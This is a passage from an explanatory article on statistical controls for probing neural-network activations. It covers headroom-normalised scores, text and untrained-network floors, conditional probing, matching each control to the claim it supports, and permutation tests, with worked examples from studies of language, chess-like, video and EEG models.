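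Dividing by the headroom matters most when floors differ. Garg probed scGPT, a network trained on gene activity in single cells, for a quantity that depends partly on sequencing depth, or how thoroughly the laboratory sequenced each cell. The probe's R² was 0.81 on one data set and 0.57 on another, but the floor from sequencing depth alone was 0.60 on the first and 0.13 on the second. The probes recovered similar shares of the headroom, 57% and 52%.

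### A case where the floor and ceiling are known

Researchers usually have to estimate the floor and ceiling. To check his method, Garg built a task from artificial meta-analyses in which he could calculate both. A meta-analysis combines several studies of the same effect. Here, study i reports an estimated effect xᵢ and a sampling variance σᵢ², which is smaller for more precise studies. The true effect also varies between studies, with variance τ², which the network is never given.

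A good meta-analysis gives each study the weight

wᵢ = 1 / (σᵢ² + τ²)

The probe's target is the logarithm of the sum of these weights. O contains only the sampling variances, while I contains both the variances and the reported effects. To predict the target well, a network has to estimate τ² from the spread of the reported effects.

Garg trained small transformers to estimate the overall effect in a meta-analysis, then tested them on meta-analyses with much larger sampling variances than those in training. These results are for the largest network, which has about 794,000 parameters.

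| | Same conditions as training | Larger sampling variances |
|---|---|---|
| Probe R² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| U | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The probe's R² fell by more than a third, but the network's internal estimate does not appear to have deteriorated. The ceiling also fell, because the new data contain less information about τ², and U did not fall. U was (0.64 − 0.01)/(0.82 − 0.01), or 0.78, in the original conditions and (0.40 − 0.09)/(0.47 − 0.09), or 0.82, in the new ones. Its standard deviation across five training runs was 0.06 and then 0.08, so the rise is within the noise. The result was similar when Garg probed for τ² itself, with U at 0.84 and then 0.85.

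U stayed steady, but the network's own predictions got much worse. Their squared error rose twelvefold, and it went from 3% above an ideal estimator's error to about twice as high. Some of this gap is unavoidable because the ideal estimator uses the true value of τ². U, like any probe score, does not measure how well the network used the information.

### Two ways headroom vanishes

Headroom can shrink because the floor rises or because the ceiling falls. Both are visible in a simple model. Suppose the target is

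T = O + cZ

where Z is a hidden quantity and c is how strongly the target depends on it. The full input also contains X = Z + noise. O, Z and the noise are independent and normally distributed, O and Z have variance 1, and the noise has variance v. Then

floor = 1 / (1 + c²)

headroom = c² / [(1 + c²)(1 + v)]

With c = 1 and no noise, the floor is 0.50, the ceiling is 1 and the headroom is 0.50. If c falls to 0.1, the floor rises to 0.99 and the headroom falls to 0.01. Z can still be recovered perfectly from the input, but knowing Z hardly helps to predict the target. Garg calls this weak target sensitivity.

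If c stays at 1 and the noise variance rises to 99, the floor remains 0.50 but the ceiling falls to 0.505. Garg calls this weak identification. The target depends heavily on Z, but the input contains very little information about Z.

Garg proves a general limit on the headroom for each case. The first limit depends on how fast the target can change with Z and how much Z varies once O is known. The second depends on the mutual information between X and Z once O is known. If either limit is close to zero, so is the headroom, whatever the network computes.

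Weak identification was the main cause in the meta-analysis task. The headroom fell by about 0.44 because the ceiling fell by 0.36 and the floor rose by 0.08. A researcher can fix weak identification by giving the network more informative inputs, but if the target hardly depends on the hidden quantity, she needs a different target.

### Published probes of places and dates

Garg also estimated floors for four published sets of language-model probes. In 2024, Gurnee and Tegmark reported that linear probes on Llama-2, Meta's open-weight model, could recover the coordinates of places and the dates of people and events. To estimate the floor, Garg counted the sequences of two to four characters in each name and trained several kinds of predictor on the counts. He used the original study's training examples and set the ceiling to 1. The scores are R².

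| Data set | Text floor | Probe, 7B model | Probe, 70B model | U, 7B | U, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −0.17 | 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Entertainment | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

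Spelling alone predicts the location of world places fairly well, presumably because names reflect local languages. The probes still recover most of the headroom above this floor, so the finding holds. The 7B model's probes score 0.79 on both historical figures and entertainment, but because the floors differ, they recover 46% of the headroom for historical figures and 75% for entertainment.

By contrast, the scores for New York City are not clearly above the floor. Many of the names contain a borough or a number, and the floor has a 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37. The smaller model's score is below that interval and the larger model's is inside it. The largest model did best in the original study, which led Gurnee and Tegmark to suggest that larger models may form maps of a city. Garg points out that a larger model might just make better use of the cues in the names. Probes in the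 original study also did only slightly better than chance on boroughs left out of training.

The activations may still contain the information when a probe scores below the floor. The published probes were linear, while Garg took the floor from the best of several linear and nonlinear predictors, which makes the comparison stricter.

### Nested floors for Othello

The height of the floor depends on which features the researcher includes in O. When there is no obvious choice, Garg recommends a nested series of feature sets, each containing the one before it. For the Othello network, he used three sets.

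The table shows how U changes for probes of each square's contents, with discs labelled either by colour (the absolute encoding) or by whether they belong to the player to move (the relative encoding). The ceiling is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board.

| Features in O | Floor, absolute | U, nonlinear absolute probe | U, linear absolute probe | U, linear relative probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
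| Move number and position of the square | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| The same, plus the most recent moves | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| The same, plus who placed each disc and when | 0.80 | 0.45 | −0.30 | 0.92 |

The linear absolute probe seems to recover a third of the headroom over the weakest floor, but it scores below the strongest floor. The relative probe does well against all three floors, so the evidence for a linear representation of the board in the relative encoding hardly depends on the choice of features.

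The floor depends on the predictor as well as the features. Garg's floor of 0.80 comes from a nonlinear method that combines many small decision trees. A linear predictor on the same features reaches only 0.76, which raises U for the linear absolute probe from −0.30 to −0.07. The probe then looks nearly as good as disc placement rather than much worse, but neither comparison shows that the network tracks flips.

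U was much more stable in a test on chemistry data. Garg trained a network to predict the gap between two electron energies in a molecule, then probed it for each energy separately. He built four floors from increasingly detailed descriptions of the molecule, starting with its atoms and electric charge. Across the four floors, U fell only from 0.71 to 0.69 for one energy and from 0.86 to 0.82 for the other.

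### Truth, and cues that reverse

Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that language models represent truth along a direction that transfers between data sets. Garg computed text floors from short sequences of words and characters. Within a single data set, most floors were near chance, but the floors for two sets of number comparisons, such as whether one number is larger than another, were 0.99 and 0.97. A high probe score on those two sets is therefore weak evidence that a model represents truth.

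Testing on a different kind of statement removes many of these cues. When Garg trained the text classifier on the two sets of number comparisons and tested it on Spanish–English translations, its accuracy was 0.49. The published probes, trained and tested the same way, reached 0.97, so U is 0.94. Trained on statements about cities and their negations and tested on negated translations, the classifier scored 0.50, while the probes scored 0.96 on a 13B model and 0.99 on a 70B model.

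Some other transfers went badly for both the probes and the text classifier. A text classifier trained on "larger than" statements was wrong on every "smaller than" statement, because the same wording now had the opposite label. The published probes scored 0.07 on the 13B model and 0.55 on the 70B model. Reporting the 70B result as a margin of 0.55 over a floor of 0.00 would be misleading, because an accuracy of 0.55 is close to chance. The text classifier scored 0.00 because its cue separated the two labels perfectly but assigned them in reverse.

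A similar problem arose in transfer from statements about cities to their negations. The floor was 0.35, and the probes scored 0.75 on the smaller model and 0.37 on the larger. Garg therefore compares the raw scores with both the floor and chance, instead of calculating U, when the floor is well below chance. These cases also limit the positive result, since the direction transfers well between some data sets and badly between others.

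### User attributes and tiny headroom

In 2024, Chen and colleagues used probes on a chat version of Llama-2 to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a conversation. When a prompt first asked the model about the user, the probes had accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. Garg's text classifiers, which provide the floors, scored 0.92 to 0.98 on the same conversations, and each of these probe scores was within the confidence interval of its floor.

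Language models wrote the conversations while playing users with a given attribute, so the wording was supposed to reveal that attribute. Classifiers given only the user's side did about as well as those given the whole conversation. When Garg trained the classifiers on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested them on conversations written by Llama-2-Chat, their accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90. Some of the cues therefore came from the writing style of the model that played the user.

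U is hard to interpret when floors are this high, and reporting it alone would make a difference of a few points look enormous. The education probe scored 0.96, one point below its floor of 0.97, but its U is −0.24. A second education probe, meant for steering the model's answers, scored 0.93 and has a U of −1.17.

The scores cannot show whether Llama-2-Chat represents its users. It may, but a probe could hardly demonstrate that with this data set, because the wording of the conversations reveals the attribute. A better test would use conversations without such clues.

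### What the estimates depend on

Garg could not estimate a ceiling for these language-model probes, except for Othello. A predictor needs knowledge that the probe's training examples do not contain to judge from a statement's text whether it is true. He therefore set the other ceilings to 1, the highest possible value. If the real ceiling is lower, this makes a positive U too low. A weak floor makes U too high, and better features or a better predictor could raise the floor. Garg treats U as approximate here because he cannot tell which error is larger.

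The text floors also differ conceptually from the meta-analysis floor. In the meta-analysis task, O lacks information because it leaves out the reported effects. But the character sequences in a place name contain nearly everything in the name, so with unlimited training examples, a predictor could learn where each name belongs, and the floor would rise to the ceiling.

A text floor measures what a predictor can learn from the wording with a limited number of examples. The probe's margin above that floor is what the network adds, either through knowledge from its training or through computation on the input. This fits Pimentel and colleagues' argument that activations cannot contain more information than the text but can make it easier to extract. The text classifier and the probe must have the same training examples, because extra data for either one would change the margin.

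### Conditional probing

Comparing a probe with a separate baseline can penalise a network for discarding information. A layer might drop some details of the word it is processing and add useful information about the context. Its probe could then score no higher than a probe on the original word vectors, even though the layer contains information those vectors lack.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, deal with this by giving both probes the baseline features, B. The researcher fits one probe to B, with zeros in place of the activations, H, and another to B and H together. The conditional gain is the second probe's score minus the first's, so it does not count information that H merely repeats from B.

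Suppose a label has four equally common values, determined by two independent yes/no facts, one about the word and one about its context. The baseline reveals only the fact about the word, which is 1 bit of information. The table compares three possible sets of activations.

| Activations reveal | Probe on H minus probe on B | Conditional gain |
|---|---|---|
| Word only | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Context only | 0 bits | 1 bit |
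| Word and context | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The separate comparison gives the same result for the first two cases, although in the second the activations contain everything the baseline lacks. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues used the word embeddings of ELMo and RoBERTa as baselines. According to Garg's summary of their results, deeper layers added more to the embeddings than separate comparisons had suggested.

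For numerical targets, the rise in R² from adding the activations H to the baseline B can measure the conditional gain. Garg uses O as the baseline and divides the gain by the headroom. With perfect predictors and unlimited data, this conditional version of U is never lower than the ordinary one, because adding O to the activations can't make the best prediction worse. The difference is the information about the target that O contains and the activations have lost.

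Garg objects that the undivided gain also changes with the data. In the meta-analysis task, with linear predictors throughout, the gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31 when the sampling variances increased. The estimated headroom fell from 0.62 to 0.33, so the conditional U stayed at 0.95. This objection matters for comparisons across data sets or conditions. Layers of one network compared on the same data all have the same headroom, so dividing by it does not change their order.

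These figures also show that a weak ceiling can easily inflate U. For the original conditions, the exact ceiling was 0.82 and the ordinary U was 0.78. With linear predictors, the estimated ceiling was only 0.63, and U rose to 0.95 even though the probe's R² was slightly lower (0.60 instead of 0.64). Researchers who report U should therefore say how they obtained the ceiling.

The two methods agree on Othello. Adding the activations to the record of disc placement lowered the accuracy of linear probes by 0.001 in the absolute encoding and raised it by 0.18 in the relative encoding.

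In the invented example, the researcher fits a classifier to the text features and the activations together, and its accuracy is 0.73. The conditional gain is 0.73 − 0.64 = 0.09, slightly more than the probe's margin of 0.07 over the text floor. The extra 0.02 suggests that the text classifier uses a few cues that her linear probe doesn't, but the difference is only four answers out of 200 test statements.

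## Matching the control to the claim

The invented researcher has one probe score, 0.71, and three floors: 0.50 with shuffled labels, 0.60 on an untrained network and 0.64 from the text alone. Her margin is therefore 0.21, 0.11 or 0.07, and the right one depends on what she claims.

| Claim | Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The labels are associated with the activations | The probe did well by luck, helped by the search over settings and layers | Shuffled labels |
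| The probe is not memorising | The probe recalls the label of each word or other recurring item | Control task, with one random label per item |
| This direction is special | Many directions separate the classes about as well | Random directions, scored on the real labels |
| Training created the information | Random weights preserve enough of the input for a probe to use | Untrained network |
| The network computes more than the text shows | The wording reveals the label | Classifier on the text alone |

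A control sets a floor for a claim only if the rival explanation it tests would undermine that claim. If the researcher cited her margin of 0.21 over shuffled labels as evidence that the network computes more than the text shows, she would overstate the relevant margin threefold. The 0.21 margin is correct for the more modest claim that labels and activations are associated.

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) pairs claims with rivals and controls in the same way, for research on whether language models can explain their own answers. Its rule for building a control is to match everything that could produce the effect without the property under test, remove that property, and report whatever the match left out.

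### One score against several floors

*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (Zare, 2026) reports three kinds of control on the same task. The task was to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people by probing activations from BIOT, a network trained on electrical brain recordings.

| Condition | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Trained BIOT | 0.836 |
| Shuffled diagnoses, average of 100 runs | 0.503 |
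| Untrained BIOT | 0.835 |
| Hand-built signal features, larger set | 0.835 |

None of the 100 shuffles reached the real score, so the diagnoses are clearly associated with the activations. But the untrained network and the hand-built features did practically as well as the trained network, so there is no sign that BIOT's training helped. A modest benefit from training is still possible, because Zare tried only one untrained copy and the interval for the difference between the two networks runs from −4.6 to 6.0 points.

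A control can also seem suitable but fail to test the relevant alternative explanation. Eftekharizadeh gave language models multiple-choice questions with a sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer, and asked them to explain their answers. In one model, a direction in the activations predicted which answer the sentence had named, with an R² of 0.95. Editing the activations along this direction had a larger effect than editing them along a random direction with matching geometry. However, editing along a direction fitted the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect. The random-direction control tested whether any similar edit would have the same effect, but only the scrambled-label control tested whether the fitting procedure itself produces influential directions.

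### Conditions for a fair control

A fair control differs from the real run only in what the researcher removed or randomised. The probe family, tuning budget, data, layer selection and random seeds should otherwise stay the same, because the margin would partly reflect any differences in them.

Changing the type of classifier can change the margin considerably. Zare compared hand-built features with REVE, another network trained on brain recordings, for detecting seizures. REVE's AUROC was 0.793. The features reached 0.715 with the same kind of linear classifier and 0.739 with a nonlinear one, which reduced the margin from 7.8 points to 5.4. The linear comparison shows whether the features or REVE's outputs are more useful to a linear classifier. The nonlinear comparison is a better test of the claim that a network computes more than simple features show, because that claim concerns any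 simple predictor, not just a linear one. This is the main exception to using the same probe family for both the network and the control.

The control should also get the same amount of tuning as the real probe. Mehrafarin and Konstas reused the real probe's penalty on large weights for each control probe. This keeps the two probes alike, but another penalty might suit the control labels better, so the floor may be slightly low. Bollepally and colleagues tuned their baselines by cross-validation, which gives each one a fairer chance. Jiang matched the control probes to the real ones in capacity and training budget.

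Differences in training or samples can make a comparison worthless. In another experiment, Zare trained REVE further on either correct or scrambled diagnoses, then tested it on a Korean data set. The average scores were nearly equal, at 0.8397 with correct labels and 0.8392 with scrambled ones. Zare does not treat this as a test of the labels, because the runs with correct labels could make up to 20 passes through the data while the others could make only 10, and the two groups used unpaired random seeds. On a different task, Zare calculates no margin because REVE's score came from 3,000 recording segments and the other scores came from a separate sample of 4,807.

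When a control replaces the labelled items, the replacements need to resemble the originals. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) probes a small language model for categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings. One control replaces each category with random tokens of similar frequency, length and vector size, among other properties, so a probe can't beat the floor just by detecting common or short words. The study loosens the match when it has no suitable token. Eftekharizadeh found that directions of equal length can produce edits of unequal size, and so recommends measuring and reporting such mismatches.

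The researcher should also repeat the control with several random seeds. Zare's three untrained copies of REVE scored 0.691, 0.696 and 0.687 on seizure detection. One copy would have been enough there, but a single run could not have shown how little the scores varied.

### Controls at chance by construction

Some controls can only score at chance. Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026) report one in *Have I Seen Enough?*, alongside several more informative controls. They probed seven video question-answering models to predict whether the frames shown so far contain the evidence needed to answer a question. If the question is about an object's colour, for example, the label is "not ready" until the object appears. The table gives results for 1,204 short video windows.

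| Condition | AUROC | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the activations | 0.733–0.905 | |
| Last prompt token at layer 0 | 0.500 | None |
| Labels shuffled within groups | 0.467–0.506 | Luck, or differences between groups |
| Elapsed time | 0.527 | "Ready" windows come later in the video |
| Pixel statistics | 0.576–0.659 | Brightness, contrast or motion reveals the label |
| Visual input at layer 0 | 0.579–0.683 | Raw image features reveal the label |

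Layer 0 is the input to the network before any processing. The last token of the prompt is the same whether or not the evidence has appeared, so its layer-0 vector is also the same, and no probe can use it to tell the two cases apart. A score other than 0.500 would mean there is a mistake in the code or the data. Ben-Ami and colleagues point out that this control "cannot fail" and should never serve as evidence on its own.

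Visual input at layer 0 is a real floor, because "ready" and "not ready" windows contain different images. Pixel statistics give a second floor that doesn't depend on the model. This pixel floor is a range across four ways of choosing the "not ready" windows, and even the weakest probe result exceeded its own pixel floor by 0.16.

The choice of windows has an even larger effect on a predictor that uses only elapsed time. Its AUROC was 0.950 when every "not ready" window came from before the evidence, and 0.527 when these windows came from both before and after the evidence.

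Probes can also score above chance on shuffled labels. One of the study's other data sets combines videos from four sources, and 57% to 90% of the examples are "ready", depending on the source. Shuffling labels within groups preserves these differences, which raised the shuffled score to 0.578. Ben-Ami and colleagues compare their probe's score of 0.827 with 0.578 instead of 0.5.

Chance by construction is more useful when researchers design the data so that a rival explanation can score only at chance. Ben-Ami and colleagues took two questions about the same video and two windows, each containing the evidence for only one question. They paired both questions with both windows, so every window appears once as "ready" and once as "not ready". Any score that depends only on the video then has the same values in both classes, and its AUROC must be 0.5. The probe's AUROC was 0.727, which it could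 not have achieved from the video alone.

This guarantee requires the same fitted probe to score both examples that share a window. In a related experiment with artificial objects added to videos, the two examples could fall into different cross-validation folds, and the visual control scored 0.069, which is as far from chance as 0.931. Keeping both examples in the same fold returned the score to 0.500. A control that should score at chance can therefore reveal a problem with the split, although it adds no support for the claim when it does score at chance.

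### Controls that keep real signal

A control sets the floor too high if it retains the signal that the claim is about. Random projections do this, and simple classifiers can too. One of Bollepally and colleagues' baselines assigns each text to the emotion with the nearest average activation vector, with 52.1% accuracy. This baseline uses the real activations and labels, so the probe's 11.5-point margin over it measures the difference between two ways of reading the same activations, not how much information about emotion they contain.

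In the same study, a probe fitted to the token embeddings, before the first layer, reached 54.5% accuracy. This is a suitable floor for the claim that later layers make emotion easier to read. It is too high for the claim that the trained network as a whole contains information about emotion, because training also shaped the embeddings.

*Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) shows how far apart such floors can be. It looks for directions that distinguish groups of image models, such as models with standard and robust training. Directions derived from the contrast between groups had an AUROC of 0.874 on held-out models. Random directions reached 0.795, presumably because the study first ranked them by the same contrast. With permuted group labels, the score was 0.474. Comparison with the 0.795 floor tests whether deriving directions is better than choosing among random ones. The relevant floor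 for the simpler claim that the groups differ is 0.474.

### When the prompt is the main rival

Some researchers derive a direction from one set of prompts and score it on another. Such a probe can't memorise the labels it is scored on, so its capacity is no longer the main concern, but its score may depend on which prompts the researcher used to build it.

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* measures this effect for evaluation awareness. The study placed identical task text in six framings that announced a test and six that suggested ordinary use. For each of the 36 pairs of framings, it computed a direction as the difference between the average activations. It then scored each direction on 400 separate prompts by how far its AUROC got from 0.5 at any layer.

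The choice of framing could reverse the conclusion. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between score and log model size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, with 21 positive and 15 negative values. With only four models, a strong correlation can easily arise by chance, but the slopes largely held when the study scored each combination on separate halves of the 400 prompts. The differences therefore came mostly from the framings rather than the choice of test items.

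Only 0.8% of the variance in the scores came from differences between the models. Different framings also ranked the models differently, so adding test items hardly improves the reliability of comparisons between models. On a scale from 0 to 1, that reliability was 0.018 with one framing pair, and it would rise to only 0.021 with unlimited test items but to 0.541 with unlimited framings. These figures vary between model families, and they do not describe all prompts that researchers might use, because the framings were written for the study. However, the conflicting correlations from two earlier studies both fell within the range found in this one.

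To set a floor for published directions that came from pairs of prompts, the study also reversed the difference within each pair at random, as Luo and colleagues did. The resulting directions reached 70 to 116% of the published scores for four Qwen2.5 models. For the smallest model, the published score was 0.211. That looks promising against the floor of 0.148 from one of the two prompt formats in the original code, but the other format gave a floor of 0.206, which leaves almost no margin.

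This floor tests whether one direction's score depends on the meaning of its labels, but not whether another framing would give a similar score. To compare models, a researcher needs to build directions from many framings, score every model with each direction and report all the scores.

### Should a probe have to beat the highest floor?

Requiring a probe to beat its highest floor is a simple and cautious rule. The invented probe passes, because 0.71 is above 0.64. But if it had scored 0.62, the rule would leave the researcher with nothing to report, even though she would still have evidence that the labels are associated with the activations and, if the probe's 0.02 lead over the untrained network were more than noise, that training helped. She would only have to give up the claim that the network computes more than the text shows.

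The rule also gives too much weight to controls that keep real signal, since these tend to score highest. A high floor is not cautious when the researcher wants to show that a probe has failed. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, the study's directions scored below the random-direction floor in six of seven models, but below the permuted-label floor in only three. The study uses permuted labels as its main control because the higher random-direction floor would have made its criticism easier to support.

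It is therefore better to report each floor with its claim, although some claims combine several others. For example, a researcher who says that training taught a network something simpler methods miss has to show that the trained network beats both the untrained network and the best simple predictor. Zare also requires that the test data not overlap with the network's training data, and rejects the combined claim at the first condition that fails, which happened on every task.

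On seizure detection, REVE's AUROC was 0.10 above the average for its untrained copies and 0.29 above the average with shuffled labels, which is evidence that training helped. Whether REVE beats simpler methods is still unsettled, because the interval for its margin over the strongest hand-built baseline includes zero (−0.4 to 11.2 points).

### Can authors choose a convenient floor?

Matching floors to claims limits how much authors can gain by reporting whichever floor makes their probe look best, because a floor that is easy to beat supports only a modest claim. Huq and colleagues, for example, conclude from their shuffled-label control only that their probes depend on meaningful labels.

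Authors can still choose a weak version of the right control. On a sleep-staging task, Zare found that a network called CBraMod had an AUROC of 0.683, compared with 0.675 for a larger set of hand-built features and 0.686 for a smaller set. Comparing the network only with the larger set would have made it look slightly better than hand-built features, when the smaller set slightly outperformed it. On every task, Zare subtracts the better feature set's score from the network's.

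Braun (2026) encountered a similar problem in *Excess Separability* with probes that test whether a language model saw a benchmark during training. These probes compare benchmark questions with questions the model has not seen, so any difference in wording between the two sets can raise the score. Braun requires both randomised labels and the strongest classifier a researcher can build from surface differences. But in simulations where the model had seen none of the questions, the rate of false detections ranged from 0.03 to 0.99 depending on the size of the control set.

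Braun compares margins between layers, because a text floor that is the same at every layer cancels out. The result then depends less on the chosen features, but the comparison only works if the other effects of wording are also constant across layers. In real models, the baseline varied by as much as 29.1 accuracy points between layers, so Braun had to estimate and subtract that variation too.

Researchers can make their choices easier to check by stating which features and classifiers they tried, or by reporting nested floors. They can also look for cues before they run a probe. Ben-Ami and colleagues' software measures how well each visible property of the input predicts the label, and does not create the data set if any property's predictive power exceeds a set limit. It treats AUROCs of 0.428 and 0.572 the same because they are equally far from chance. The software exempts cues that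 the design makes unavoidable, such as elapsed time in a growing video clip, but names them so that readers know which floors to look for.

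## When the difference from the floor exceeds noise

On 200 test statements, the invented probe gets 42 more answers right than it does with shuffled labels, 22 more than with the untrained network, and 14 more than the text classifier. Another sample of statements or another run of the controls would change all three margins, so the researcher needs to know how likely chance alone is to produce margins this large.

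### The permutation p-value

For shuffled labels, the p-value has the same form as in the earlier test against random networks. If b of B shuffled scores equal or exceed the real one, then

p = (b + 1) / (B + 1)

A small value means that a score this high would be rare if the labels had nothing to do with the activations.

The added 1s count the real run. Under the null hypothesis, the real labels are one more random arrangement, so the real score is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 scores. It comes first with probability 1/(B + 1) and first or second with probability 2/(B + 1).

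Leaving out the 1s produces too many false claims. Suppose one of 20 shuffles beats the real score. Then b/B is 1/20, or 0.05, which meets the usual limit. But the real score ranks second of 21, and under the null hypothesis it would rank first or second 2/21 of the time, or 9.5%. When no shuffle reaches the real score, b/B is 0, which would mean that chance could never produce such a result.

In the invented example, the researcher runs 999 shuffles and none reaches 0.71, so p = 1/1,000. If she treats each test answer as an independent coin flip, she can also calculate the probability exactly:

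P(at least 142 correct) = Σ (200 choose k) / 2^200, summed over k from 142 to 200

The result is about 1.3 in a billion. This is consistent with the p-value of 0.001, which is the smallest value that 999 shuffles can give.

### How many permutations to run

*Learning to Read Out* used 20 shuffles for each word category it probed, and notes that the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21, or about 0.048. A category is therefore significant at the 0.05 level only if its real accuracy is higher than all 20 shuffled accuracies.

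The study also compares accuracy with the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores, which it describes as slightly less strict. With 20 scores and the usual interpolation, that percentile is only a twentieth of the way from the second-highest score to the highest, so an uninformative probe could exceed it nearly 9.5% of the time. This matters little for the main result, because by the end of the network's training the median accuracy was 0.272 above the median threshold.

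The number of permutations sets the smallest p-value a permutation test can report, so a p-value at that limit does not estimate how rare the score is. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) describes a reported p of 0.0001 from tests with 10,000 permutations as the resolution of the test. Two results at the same limit can therefore differ greatly in strength.

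P-values above the limit are themselves noisy estimates. If the true value is 0.05, 100 shuffles will usually give an estimate between 0.02 and 0.10, and 1,000 shuffles will usually give one between 0.036 and 0.064. The researcher should fix the number of shuffles in advance, because adding shuffles until p drops below 0.05 produces too many false positives.

### Correcting for the search over layers

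Testing 32 layers makes it more likely that at least one will pass by chance. To account for this, the Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so each layer has to reach p ≤ 0.05/32, or about 0.0016. With B shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so B must be at least 639. With exactly 639 shuffles, a layer fails if even one of them reaches its real score.

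The table gives the lowest passing accuracy on 200 balanced test statements, calculated from the binomial distribution and again treating answers as independent coin flips.

| Test | Correct answers needed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, chosen without the test set | 113 | 0.565 |
| Any of 32 layers, with Bonferroni correction | 122 | 0.61 |

The invented probe passes both tests easily. The probability of 142 or more correct answers is only about 4 in 100 million, even after multiplying by 32. A score of 0.59 would pass the first test and fail the second, so a reader would need to know how the researcher chose the layer.

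The Bonferroni correction is often too strict for a search across layers, because neighbouring layers are similar and testing 32 of them amounts to fewer than 32 independent tests. The researcher can instead repeat the search in every shuffled run, using the same shuffled labels at all 32 layers, and calculate p by comparing the best real score with the best score from each shuffled run.

This method accounts for the correlation between layers without requiring an estimate of it. If all 32 probes gave identical answers, the threshold would be 0.565, the same as for one layer. It would be about 0.595 if the layers behaved like eight independent ones, and about 0.61 if all 32 were independent. Shuffling separately for each layer would lose this advantage, because it would make the layers' chance scores independent.

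The method also needs fewer repetitions. In principle, 19 shuffles are enough to reach p = 0.05, although several hundred give a steadier estimate. The researcher can compare every layer's real score with the same distribution to see which layers pass.

Searching for the best layer can raise the floor, as the medical study by Mishra and colleagues shows. They probed every second layer of four language models and scored each probe on medical statements in four writing styles, such as textbook prose and clinical notes. When they shuffled the training labels, the AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers. But the best layer's AUROC averaged 0.557 across the 16 combinations of model and style, and the highest was 0.622.

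A shuffled AUROC of 0.622 is about three standard deviations of sampling noise above 0.5, which would be surprising at a layer chosen in advance. It is unremarkable as the highest of about 240 scores, because the highest would average about 0.61 if the scores were independent.

With the real labels, Mishra and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.77, well above even the highest shuffled score. A weaker probe whose best layer scored 0.62 would appear to have a margin of 0.13 over 0.488, but one of the shuffled probes scored just as high.

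### When a large margin is inconclusive

The same margin can be convincing in one experiment and inconclusive in another because null distributions differ in width. Zare ran 100 shuffles on each of several tasks involving electrical brain recordings. The table shows four of these tasks, with each margin divided by the standard deviation of the shuffled scores. Frontotemporal dementia is a rarer form of dementia than Alzheimer's disease.

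| Task and network | AUROC | Shuffled average | Standard deviation | Margin in standard deviations | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure or not, REVE | 0.793 | 0.502 | 0.010 | 29 | 0.0099 |
| Alzheimer's or healthy, REVE | 0.860 | 0.507 | 0.114 | 3.1 | 0.0099 |
| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal, BIOT | 0.687 | 0.498 | 0.090 | 2.1 | 0.0198 |
| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal, REVE | 0.670 | 0.517 | 0.106 | 1.4 | 0.0990 |

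In the last row, REVE's margin is 0.153, but nine of the 100 shuffles scored at least as high, so p = 10/101. Zare concludes that this control does not establish, at the 0.05 level, that the score depends on the diagnoses. If the shuffled scores followed a bell curve, REVE would have needed a score of about 0.69 to reach that level.

The null distribution is so wide because the comparison involves only 59 people, and every recording from one person has the same diagnosis. On the seizure task, each patient contributes recordings of both kinds, so Zare could shuffle labels among thousands of segments. On that task, a margin of 0.153 would have been 15 standard deviations.

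A p-value of 0.099 is not evidence that REVE's activations lack information about the diagnosis. The p-value is uncertain, since nine of the 100 shuffles scored at least as high as the real labels, which is compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 16%. This control also averaged each person's recordings into one vector, whereas the main analysis of the same task used separate segments. REVE scored 0.767 in the main analysis, but Zare did not run that version with shuffled labels.

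BIOT passed on the same two diagnoses with a score only 0.017 higher than REVE's. This doesn't show that BIOT is the better network, because its probe used separate segments while REVE's used averages. Even with identical methods, one significant and one non-significant result would not show that the networks differ. Testing that requires an interval for the difference between their scores.

### A double rule for rejecting a score

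Researchers can also use the null distribution to check the control itself. Adeika and Osuagwu (2026), in *How large an effect would we have seen?*, studied classifiers that try to identify speech from electrodes on the scalp. They reject a result in either of two cases:

- the average shuffled score is significantly above chance
- the real score does not exceed the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores

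The first condition guards against faults in the pipeline. If meaningless labels still give scores above chance, information may be leaking between the training and test sets and inflating the real score too. Adeika and Osuagwu shuffled labels within each participant, because shuffling across participants could raise the null scores for reasons unrelated to the words.

In one data set, ten people said one of four Spanish words aloud. Chance was 0.250, and a classifier using all 128 scalp electrodes reached 0.423. For this set of electrodes and five others, the average score over 50 shuffles was between 0.2385 and 0.2409. No shuffle reached the real score, so p = 1/51 for each set.

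A second data set recorded 14 people as they positioned their mouths to pronounce one of seven speech sounds. Here the classifier had to identify the sound for a person it had not trained on, and chance was 0.143. Adeika and Osuagwu ran 20 shuffles for each of three inputs.

| Input | Real accuracy | Highest shuffled accuracy | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalp signals at 8–13 Hz | 0.1726 | 0.1647 | 0.048 |
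| Electrodes over speech-motor areas | 0.1781 | 0.1737 | 0.048 |
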